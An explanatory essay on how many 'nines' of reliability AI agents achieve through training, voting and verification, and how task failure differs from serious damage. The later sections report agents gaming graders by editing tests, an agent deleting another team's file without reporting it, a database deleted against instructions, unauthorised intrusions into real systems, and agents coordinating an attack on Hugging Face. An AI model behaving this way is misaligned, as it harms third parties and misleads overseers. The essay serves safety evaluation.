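The teacher's role in that result fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that, in tests, a model gained new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions. The dispute is mostly about where the first success comes from. Someone who wants a reliable agent cares more about whether training can then make success consistent, because an agent that sends payments gets only one attempt at each.

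For the same reason, training a model directly for pass@k can be a mistake. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this can lower pass@1. Pass@k training gives a task with success rate p a weight of k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k at 8, the weight is 0.06 for a task the model passes half the time, but less than a millionth for one it passes 90% of the time, so the training almost ignores tasks that already have one nine. Training for pass^k would give more weight to tasks with higher success rates, using the formula kp^(k−1). But that weight never exceeds k, so it would speed up the toy model by a constant factor and still leave the failure rate falling as 1/t.

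### Repeat success in agents that use tools

Du and colleagues measured success on repeated runs directly. Between the first and last thirds of training, the share of tasks their agent solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 83.2% to 87.9%, while the share it solved all eight times rose from 28.3% to 39.4%. Training therefore added more consistency than new ability. Of the tasks the agent solved at least once, it solved 34% every time in the first third of training and 45% in the last.

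Those were the tasks the agent trained on. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from other projects, its single-attempt success rate rose from 64.0% to 70.4%, a gain of less than a tenth of a nine. The 70.4% was the best score at any point in the run. With two other programs for running the agent, the rate rose from 62.4% to 68.2% and from 57.2% to 66.6%. The run was short, with only 24 attempts per task, so these results don't show how much the method could improve reliability.

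*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports much faster progress on a test of tool use in which the tools returned their results in an unfamiliar format:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0.2 |
| 40 | 57% | 0.4 |
| 80 | 75% | 0.6 |
| 160 | 82% | 0.7 |
| 240 | 91% | 1.0 |
| 280 | 90% | 1.0 |

Training added nearly one nine of reliability. Tripling the training from 80 to 240 steps cut failures by a factor of 2.8, close to the 1/t decline in the toy model. The match may be a coincidence, since it rests on a few measurements of one run. The trained agents kept exploring when the test redirected them to different tools or values, while agents that had only learned to imitate examples almost never did.

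*User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) also found higher pass^k in every domain it tested, and credits the simulated conversations it used as training data. These results show that training can make occasional success frequent, but none of the success rates measured above goes much beyond one nine. The training signal fades most between the second nine and the fourth, a range these results don't test.

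### One score for a whole attempt

Karpathy had a more basic objection to reinforcement learning. An agent may work for minutes or hours and then get a single score, which training applies to everything it did. If it took three wrong turns before finding the answer, training reinforces those too. Karpathy told Patel that this is like "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would go back over the work and decide which parts had gone well.

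A pass-or-fail score also carries less information as the agent improves. It carries one bit when passing and failing are equally likely, but only 0.08 of a bit at 99% success and 0.01 at 99.9%. Late in training, Du and colleagues' agent produced about 91,000 tokens (words or parts of words) over 83 turns for each score.

But a noisy signal can still improve an agent on average. Wrong turns that are rewarded in successful attempts are also penalized in failed ones, so over many groups of attempts these updates largely cancel out, unless the wrong turns affect the result. Davis and Recht show that the average update raises the chance of a correct answer. Du and colleagues' agent learned to reread its edits although it was never scored on rereading. Karpathy is right that the method wastes most of what happens in an attempt, but this makes learning slow and expensive, not impossible.

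The obvious remedy is to score each step, but Karpathy said it is hard to know how much credit a half-finished solution deserves. Many labs use another language model as the judge, but the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one case he described, a model suddenly got perfect marks in mathematics with answers that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string the judge had never seen and rated as certainly correct. He thought such judges might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not 100 or 1,000. Adding the nonsense string to the judge's training fixes that case, but the judge still has other mistakes to exploit.

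Kim and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem without a judge. All the continuations of a failed attempt share the same beginning, so any difference in their scores must come from what the model did after the cut. Guidance from a teacher also supplies more than one bit, since a worked solution shows the model what to do, not just whether it succeeded. Karpathy expected new methods in which models review their own work, and thought the field needed three to five more advances of that size.

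### When the score is wrong

All of this depends on a reliable verifier, and much office work has none. Witkin adds in the essay for Arachne that even a well-defined task can have several acceptable solutions, and that users legitimately disagree about which they want. If 2% of customers want the opposite of what the rest want, and the agent can't tell who they are, training can't raise its success rate above 98%, or 1.7 nines.

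Verifiers also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter more as the agent improves. If an answer key wrongly rejects 1% of correct work, about ten of every eleven failures recorded for an agent with three nines are false. If the false failures occur at random, they mostly add noise and slow training. But if the verifier always rejects a particular kind of correct solution, training teaches the agent to avoid it.

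Wrongly accepted work is worse, because training reinforces it. In about 2.5% of the tasks that Du and colleagues inspected, the grading program applied the reference solution itself, so the agent's work made no difference to the score. Agents also found shortcuts, such as reading the answer in the project's history or editing the tests, in up to a fifth of cases before the researchers hid the history, restricted internet access and withheld the tests until grading. Without such defences, each successful shortcut earns full marks and becomes more likely next time, so the measured success rate can have more nines than the agent's real success rate.

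## Can checking, retries and voting add nines that the model lacks?

Reinforcement learning adds nines by changing the model. A developer can also leave the model as it is, run it several times, and either let the answers outvote one another or discard the ones that fail a check. The idea is older than AI agents. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computer out of parts that misfire at random. His simplest answer was to feed the same data to three identical machines and believe the majority. If each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

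3η² − 2η³

This turns an error rate of 1% into 0.03%, a gain of one and a half nines.

The part that takes the majority vote can fail too, so the result is wrong at least as often as that part is. Von Neumann calculated that once the parts' error rate reaches one in six, a long chain of such votes is no better than a coin toss. He avoided relying on any single part by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires. With good enough parts and enough wires, he could make the error as small as he liked.

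AI agents hardly have this problem, because an ordinary program can count their votes almost perfectly. The assumption that errors are independent is a bigger problem for them. Von Neumann thought it "a good deal more realistic" to assume that malfunctions depend on one another, but he used the simpler assumption of independence in his calculations.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a program keeps asking a model the same question and accepts the first answer to lead by k votes. Each vote is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The sequence with the right winner contains k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Those are the odds that the right answer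 wins, which gives

error = 1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k)

With p at 99% and k at 3, the odds are 99³ to 1, or about a million to one. Voting raises reliability from two nines to six, and the average number of votes, roughly k/(2p − 1), is only 3.06. Each further vote of lead adds two more nines. Each nine therefore takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy said, which here is about half a model call.

| Chance that one vote is right | Nines added per extra vote of lead | Votes per nine |
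|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 28 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2,900 |

Below 50%, voting does harm. A model that is right 40% of the time, and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, loses a race to three 77% of the time. (If its wrong answers are scattered, the right one can still win by being the most common.)

### A million moves without an error

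Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this formula to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong one spoils the solution. Their system, MAKER, handles each move separately:

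1. A program sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results from it.
3. The program throws away any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies tend to come from a confused model.
4. It collects replies until one leads by three votes, then uses the winning position for the next move.

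The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that got about one move in a thousand wrong. At exactly that rate, it would have about a 1 in 10^456 chance of finishing the puzzle without voting. By the formula, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. MAKER got every move right in the full run.

This took at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million in all. Meyerson and colleagues had estimated the cost for several models beforehand. Larger reasoning models made errors at similar rates but cost more per reply, so choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars. The lead k has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a puzzle ten times as long would cost a little more than ten times as much.

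The saving depends on splitting the task into small steps. If each copy of the model had to produce 10,000 moves before a vote, almost every reply would contain a mistake, and two replies would rarely match. With an error rate of one in a thousand per move and the same k, this would cost about 22,000 times as much as voting on single moves, according to the paper's cost formula.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve it. They put the strategy in the prompt, and Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the work, describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan. Each move has exactly one right answer, so a program can count identical replies, and all the moves are about equally hard. The researchers also knew the answers, so they could measure the error rate on a sample before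 paying for the full run.

An agent answering a customer's complaint has none of these advantages. No two copies of the model would write the same letter, so voting would require a way to judge which letters give the same answer. The best way to split the job is also unclear. In an early test, a version of MAKER that works out its own subtasks multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right. That goes beyond following a supplied plan, but the test covered only arithmetic.

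### When the votes are not independent

Even in the puzzle, errors were not fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there would have been one or two such moves at most. They found many more until the program started discarding long and badly formatted replies.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. In both wrong replies the paper prints, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto that peg. They counted as different answers only because one put disk 13 at the front of the list and the other put it at the back. If the replies had matched, their votes would have added up against the right move.

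Voting can't fix errors that most of the votes share, no matter how many votes there are. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, and half of its errors come from questions on which it almost always gives the same wrong answer. Voting can remove the other half, which raises reliability from 2 nines to 2.3. More votes can't raise it further, because on the remaining questions they only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

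Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the programs' outputs are put to a vote. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Twenty-three of them got more than 99.9% of a million random tests right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two of them. If the failures had been independent, about 127 tests would have had two or more failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

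About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Working separately did not prevent these mistakes because everyone found the same parts of the problem hard. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method could be much less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless.

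*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. Using five agent systems and 23 models, the agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the entrance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different languages seems to have helped little, since by Shape of Code's count the programs within each language failed together on about 425 tests.

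Voting still added about half a nine. A single program failed 387 times per million tests on average, and a majority of three failed 131 times. If the programs had been equally good and had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed less than once per million tests, a gain of nearly three nines. Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed, which is less impressive than it sounds because a trio never fails if two of its programs never fail.

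Language models make the same mistakes outside programming too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote could not tell which. (The vote was at a disadvantage, because 14 of the voters were no better than the best model and some were presumably much worse.)

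The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. This may be because training removes careless errors first and leaves errors on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Adding a model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that variety in the code doesn't show whether programs fail independently either.

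Comparing two results can catch errors even when voting doesn't help. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 ran two separate programs for its flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed. Swedish railway signals turned red when their two programs disagreed. An accounts agent could likewise process each invoice twice, pay only if the results matched, and send the rest to a person. If each attempt were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, about 2% of invoices would go to a person, and at most one in 10,000 would be paid wrongly. This check would add two nines at little cost without relying on the agent's own estimate of its uncertainty, but it would miss mistakes that both attempts shared.

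Separate attempts can share mistakes, so a developer can't multiply their error rates and claim the product as the error rate of the voting system. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that aircraft need. The developer has to test the whole voting system instead. MAKER made a million moves without an error, which by the rule of three supports an error rate below about three in a million per move after voting, whereas the formula predicted one in a billion.

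### Checks and retries

A verifier can identify a right answer even when most attempts are wrong. If an agent fixes a bug on only one attempt in ten, good tests can pick out that attempt, while a vote might reject it.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the verifier passes all good work but also a share a of bad work. The agent tries again until something passes. The share of accepted work that is bad is then

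(1 − p)a / (p + (1 − p)a)

| Success per attempt | Verifier passes 10% of bad work | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 47% | 8.3% | 0.9% |

A verifier that misses 1% of bad work adds about two nines to a model that is already fairly reliable. More retries can't add a third, because the agent only retries work that the verifier rejected, and the remaining errors are in work that the verifier accepted. To add more nines, the developer needs a better verifier, a better model, or a second verifier that misses different errors. Wrongly rejecting good work matters less, since it mostly leads to extra attempts.

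When an agent can't do a task at all, each retry gives the verifier another chance to accept bad work. If the verifier passes 1% of bad work, there is a 63% chance that it accepts at least one of 100 attempts. A sensible system stops after a few rejections and asks a person.

The formula also assumes that the verifier misses bad work at random, but a set of tests misses the same faults every time. In Karpathy's payment bug, an agent matched payments to accounts by email address. If the agent had also written the tests, it would probably have given each test customer only one address, and the tests would have missed the bug however often they ran.

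### Mistakes that stay in view

Agents often retry in the same conversation, with the failed attempt still visible. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found a reason to avoid this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

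To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when more of their past answers were wrong. Larger models were more accurate in long conversations without errors, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and after many wrong sums the likely continuation is another wrong sum. This may partly explain why step accuracy falls during long runs.

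Reasoning models from the same Qwen3 family did not have the problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. These models also worked out each turn afresh, without referring to their earlier answers. Asking models without reasoning to check their own work did not fully solve the problem, but deleting the history helped. MAKER gets the same benefit by showing each copy only the current position and the last move.

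The test was artificial, though the paper reports the same effect in agents on more realistic tasks. It also reports that majority voting hardly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. The likely difference is that MAKER corrects each step before the next one builds on it.

### Which tasks benefit now

The clearest gains in 2026 come from programming. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two large software engineering (SWE) projects in which agents did what looks like 3 to 12 months of useful human work after an hour or two of human instruction. The agents wrote tests, ran them, fixed what failed and repeated this for a long time. They often set poor priorities or declared the work finished too early, but these mistakes rarely mattered because the next round could correct them.

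The essay estimates that in March the 50% time horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The essay attributes most of the gap to the kind of task, not to better prompting. The gain is much smaller on tasks that a developer can check during training but the agent can't check while working.

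These are one researcher's estimates from projects that the essay does not identify, and they concern long tasks more than high reliability. The essay predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on such tasks would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon only hours or days. If so, checking would let agents finish enormous jobs half the time, but their reliability on month-long jobs would still be below one nine (90%). The finished projects also had bugs, missing features and poor code, as one would expect when tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for.

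Voting and checking can add several nines today where a task breaks into small steps with definite answers, or where a program can reliably check the result. Copying figures from invoices and converting data between formats are good candidates. So is replacing a program with a faster one that must give the same outputs, because the old program can serve as the check. The agent has to finish voting or checking before it acts, since a retry can't undo a payment. Deciding whether a disputed invoice is fair remains a poor candidate, because there is no program to check the decision and ten copies of the model may all accept the same wrong argument.

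## Is failing a task the same as doing serious damage?

Like success rates, the formulas for voting and checking treat all errors alike. Anyone thinking of leaving an agent unsupervised needs to know separately how often it fails its task and how often it takes a catastrophic action, meaning one whose harm is large and hard or impossible to undo.

An agent's rate of failure and its rate of serious damage can move in opposite directions. Suppose two agents each get a million tasks. One stops and asks whenever it is unsure, which counts as a failure because the task stays unfinished. The other always continues, even when it is unsure.

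| | Agent that stops and asks | Agent that presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 800,000 | 999,000 |
| Tasks failed | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Databases deleted | 1 | 100 |
| Nines, counting all failures | 0.7 | 3 |
| Nines, counting deletions only | 6 | 4 |

An employer who looked only at success rates would choose the second agent, which fails 1/200 as often as the first but does 100 times as much serious damage.

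An agent can also do damage on a task it passes. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the AI safety firm Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A grader that checked only the free space would have passed the agent.

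### Broken rules in customer service

Rabanser and colleagues scored safety in their study of agent reliability by having GPT-4o check the record of each run on τ-bench's airline tasks for rule violations, such as refunding more than the customer had paid or opening an account for someone who gave only a name. An agent can fail a task without breaking any of these rules, for example by wrongly refusing to cancel a flight. It can also break one by skipping the identity check and still pass, because τ-bench grades the final state of the database.

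They then calculated a safety score for each model:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A mild violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. Like the success rate, though to a lesser degree, this formula can hide differences in how serious an agent's failures are. An agent that makes a small refund error on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that does something disastrous on 1% of them.

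Newer models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most capable models from each company followed them best. Most violations were mild or moderate, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind for every model.

Severe violations were rare, but the newest models still broke rules in ways that would worry an employer. Witkin, citing the study's appendix in Arachne, reports medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures seem to come from a chart that covers only the 26 airline tasks. If so, the two models differ by only one or two tasks.

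A test of this size can't measure how often a model takes catastrophic actions. Each model made 130 ordinary runs, five for each task. Even if none of them had contained a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the true rate, by the rule of three, would still have been 2.3%.

In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live one a business depends on, despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues think that testing for severe errors could have exposed the weakness before release. That is plausible if the agent deleted databases fairly often, but if it did so once in 10,000 tasks, 130 test runs would have had only about a 1.3% chance of revealing the problem.

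### Cheating

Because disasters are too rare to count in most tests, evaluators often count a more common kind of misbehaviour that can lead to them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the firm launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here covers tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios, repeating each version of a scenario five times. These are some of the results, including several that Faisal reports:

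| Model | Runs with cheating | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 0.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.2 |

The best and worst models are almost two nines apart. The figures are rough because there are so few scenarios, and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The figures also aren't rates of serious damage, since an agent that edits a test to make it pass may harm nobody. But an agent that ignores limits when it cheats may also ignore them when more is at stake.

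User reports give some idea of how often misbehaviour does serious damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from public posts, which a language model sorted by harm. About 41% involved no real damage, 38% a loss the user could recover from, 17% damage that took real effort to fix, and 3.4% (121 reports) irreversible or critical harm.

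If that mix held generally, severe incidents would be about 1.5 nines rarer than incidents of any kind, but it probably doesn't, because people are more likely to post about a lost database than about an agent that did slightly more than they asked. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't turn them into a rate without knowing how many tasks went well.

### The rate depends on the opportunity

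Even with good records, it can be unclear which total to use when calculating the rate of serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. After the fourth turned up, it searched roughly 481 million and found nothing else as severe.

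The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a far higher rate in a separate test. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately turned on and the usual cyber safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

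Dividing incidents by transcripts gives these figures:

| Records examined | Incidents | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 4 | 8.1 |
| 141,000 transcripts from the first search | 3 | 4.7 |
| 43 runs of the AISI test | 9 | 0.7 |

The models and actions differed, but opportunity probably explains much of the gap. Fewer than 2% of the 481 million transcripts showed any sign of internet access, without which an agent can't reach a stranger's computer. In the AISI test, every run had internet access and a task that called for hacking.

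None of these figures predicts how often an agent will do damage in an accounts department. A better estimate would be based on the kind of work the agent will actually do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) moves towards this by simulating the company's internal use of Codex to forecast misaligned behaviour. It also tests separately whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews of its actions.

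### One in a million, a hundred times a day

Even if agents took a catastrophic action on only one task in a million, at 100 million tasks a day that would happen 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Reducing that to once a year would require a rate of one in 36.5 billion tasks, which is 10.6 nines. Confirming that rate by the rule of three would require observing about 110 billion tasks without a catastrophe, which would take all the agents together three years to complete.

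Growth in the number of tasks makes this harder. If that number grew 4.6-fold a year, in line with the capacity to run agents, the catastrophe rate per task would have to fall about tenfold (one nine) every 18 months to keep the number of catastrophes constant.

A single customer faces a much smaller risk. A firm that gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day would wait nearly three years, on average, for a one-in-a-million accident, and might reasonably decide that the work saved is worth it. The benefits also grow with the number of tasks, so agents could cause 100 accidents a day and still do more good than harm. The total number of accidents matters most when they hurt people who never chose to use the agent, such as patients whose records it leaks.

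### Shared faults

These averages don't show whether failures happen separately or together. Suppose a million copies of an agent each have a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a database on any given day. If they fail independently, about one database is deleted a day, and ten or more are deleted on the same day about once in 25,000 years. Suppose instead that the copies share a fault, and a rare event such as a malformed software update triggers it in all of them. No databases are deleted for a very long time, and then a million are deleted at once. The average rate can be the same in both cases, but people who could easily restore one database a day could not restore a million at once.

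Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. That lowers reliability from 1.7 nines to 0.4.

Even when agents could see that an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of them cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem where agents had no record of teammates' work to copy. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A developer who measures agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat as a team.

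Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of one in a thousand, only one or two would have been likely to take part.

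### Skilled work towards the wrong goal

The usual kind of failure is a mistake, such as misreading a digit, and a better program makes fewer of them. An agent with the wrong aim, however, does damage by being good at its work. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were working quite skilfully to learn how the scoring program for their test operated, and they broke in to find out.

The compounding formula for long tasks then works against safety. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, all of which have to succeed, and one task in 1,000 leads the agent to attempt it:

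| Success per step | Chance of completing the attack | Completed attacks per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 605 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 951 |

The second nine makes the agent far more useful for ordinary jobs, but also almost 120 times as dangerous. Attempts to do serious damage would have to become almost 120 times rarer to offset this. The danger can't be detected from an ordinary success rate, because an agent like this also does well on its legitimate tasks.

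### Does greater capability lower the rate?

The expected harm from a task is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that it works × damage if it works

Greater capability should lower the first of these when the attempt is a mistake. A model that is better at arithmetic sends fewer wrong refunds, and one that understands a file system is less likely to delete the wrong folder. The falling violation rates in Rabanser and colleagues' study fit this, as do some of Gray Swan's results. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

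These improvements may come more from safety training than from greater capability. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for safety, since it improved while consistency hardly did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* offers evidence for this view. Every model tried to cheat some of the time in AISI's security tests, and the rate of cheating showed no clear trend with capability. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training substantially affect this behaviour.

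AISI's figures are minimums, because the model it used to spot cheating can miss cases. Asking the agents was not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Some considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took it.

Greater capability raises the other two quantities in the formula. AISI warns that even if the rate of cheating stays the same, more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. In one case, AISI accidentally set a model an impossible task. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A weaker model would probably not have got that far. Agents can also achieve more by cooperating. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack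 together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

People also trust more capable agents with more authority. Nobody lets an agent make payments if it can't read an invoice, which limits the damage it can do. Greater capability therefore probably reduces careless damage on a given job, but makes deliberate damage, which is rarer, more serious unless training makes attempts much less common. The evidence is stronger for the reduction in careless damage, because the tests contain many small errors and hardly any disasters.

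### Limiting the damage

An employer can reduce serious damage without making the agent any better at its job. For example, one agent in the first table deletes 100 databases per million tasks. If its account can read and add records but can't delete tables, those 100 attempts produce error messages instead. The agent still fails 1,000 tasks, but none of the failures is a catastrophe.

An agent can disregard its instructions, as Replit's did, but permissions can still limit the damage. When the model in AISI's impossible task attacked the evaluation systems, it did no damage because AISI had built them securely. In Anthropic's four cases, the barrier was faulty, and similar behaviour reached real organisations.

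Barriers such as permissions also fail sometimes. If an agent attempts something forbidden on one task in 10,000, and the permissions are wrong on one system in 1,000, damage occurs on one task in ten million. That is seven nines of reliability against damage, four from the agent and three from the permissions. But multiplying the rates assumes that the agent doesn't look for gaps. An agent that tries many systems until one lets it in will find a faulty one far more often than one time in 1,000.

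Backups reduce the damage rather than the number of attempts. They work only if the agent can't access them and somebody notices the loss before newer copies overwrite the good one. A delay can make other actions reversible. For example, a company that holds its agent's payments until the evening can cancel a wrong one during the day. A leak of personal data can't be undone, so the main protection is to keep the agent away from data it doesn't need.

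Limiting how many actions an agent can take, or how many customers it serves at first, helps contain faults that all its copies share. An agent that can issue at most 50 refunds an hour can't send out a million wrong ones overnight, and a developer that gives a new version to 1% of customers first exposes only that 1% to any such fault. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that organisations require an agent to meet minimum safety scores before it moves from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to live use.

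The few steps that remain dangerous can go to a person for approval. Asking a person to approve every step works badly, as Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts showed. But if an agent takes 500 actions a day and only two can't be undone, a person can review those two and let the agent do the rest unsupervised. That reviewer has time to read both requests properly, and will probably pay more attention than someone on the four-hundredth request of the day.

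Somebody first has to decide which actions are dangerous, and the type of command may not be enough to tell. The agent in Gray Swan's test needed permission to delete files because that was its job, and requiring approval for each deletion would have left it little to do. Permission to delete only files that no other team had opened in the past month would probably have saved the other team's work. A recycle bin that kept deleted files for a week would probably have saved it too, although the space would have been freed a week later.

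## How many nines does unsupervised work need?

Recycle bins, refund limits and delayed payments limit the damage an agent's failures can do. The less damage a failure does, the fewer nines an agent needs before people can stop checking its work. Karpathy assumes that unsupervised agents need many nines, perhaps five. Some work requires that many, but a simple cost calculation shows that one or two are enough for a lot of other work.

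### When it pays to skip review

Suppose an agent fails a share f of its tasks and each failure costs L. A person can review a task at a cost of c, and for now assume that the reviewer catches every failure. An unreviewed task then loses fL on average, and a reviewed one costs c. Skipping review pays when

fL < c, or f < c/L

In nines, the agent needs more than log₁₀(L/c). For a review that costs $20, the thresholds are:

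| Loss per failure | Failure rate below which skipping review pays | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10% | 1 |
| $2,000 | 1% | 2 |
| $20,000 | 0.1% | 3 |
| $2 million | 0.001% | 5 |
| $20 million | 0.0001% | 6 |

An agent needs one more nine to work unsupervised each time the loss from a failure rises tenfold. It also needs one more each time the cost of review falls tenfold, because a cheap check is worth running even on a reliable agent. For example, an automated check that costs two cents and guards against a $200 loss is worth running until the agent reaches four nines.

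If a reviewer catches only a share r of the failures, review prevents a loss of rfL, and skipping review saves money when f < c/(rL). In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Their attention faded, and the share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With r at 13.6%, the reliability required to skip review when a failure would lose $20,000 falls from 3 nines to 2.1.

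The agent still isn't safe at the new threshold, because the employer loses about $147 per task whether or not anyone reviews the work. The employer would do better to improve the review or not use the agent for that job.

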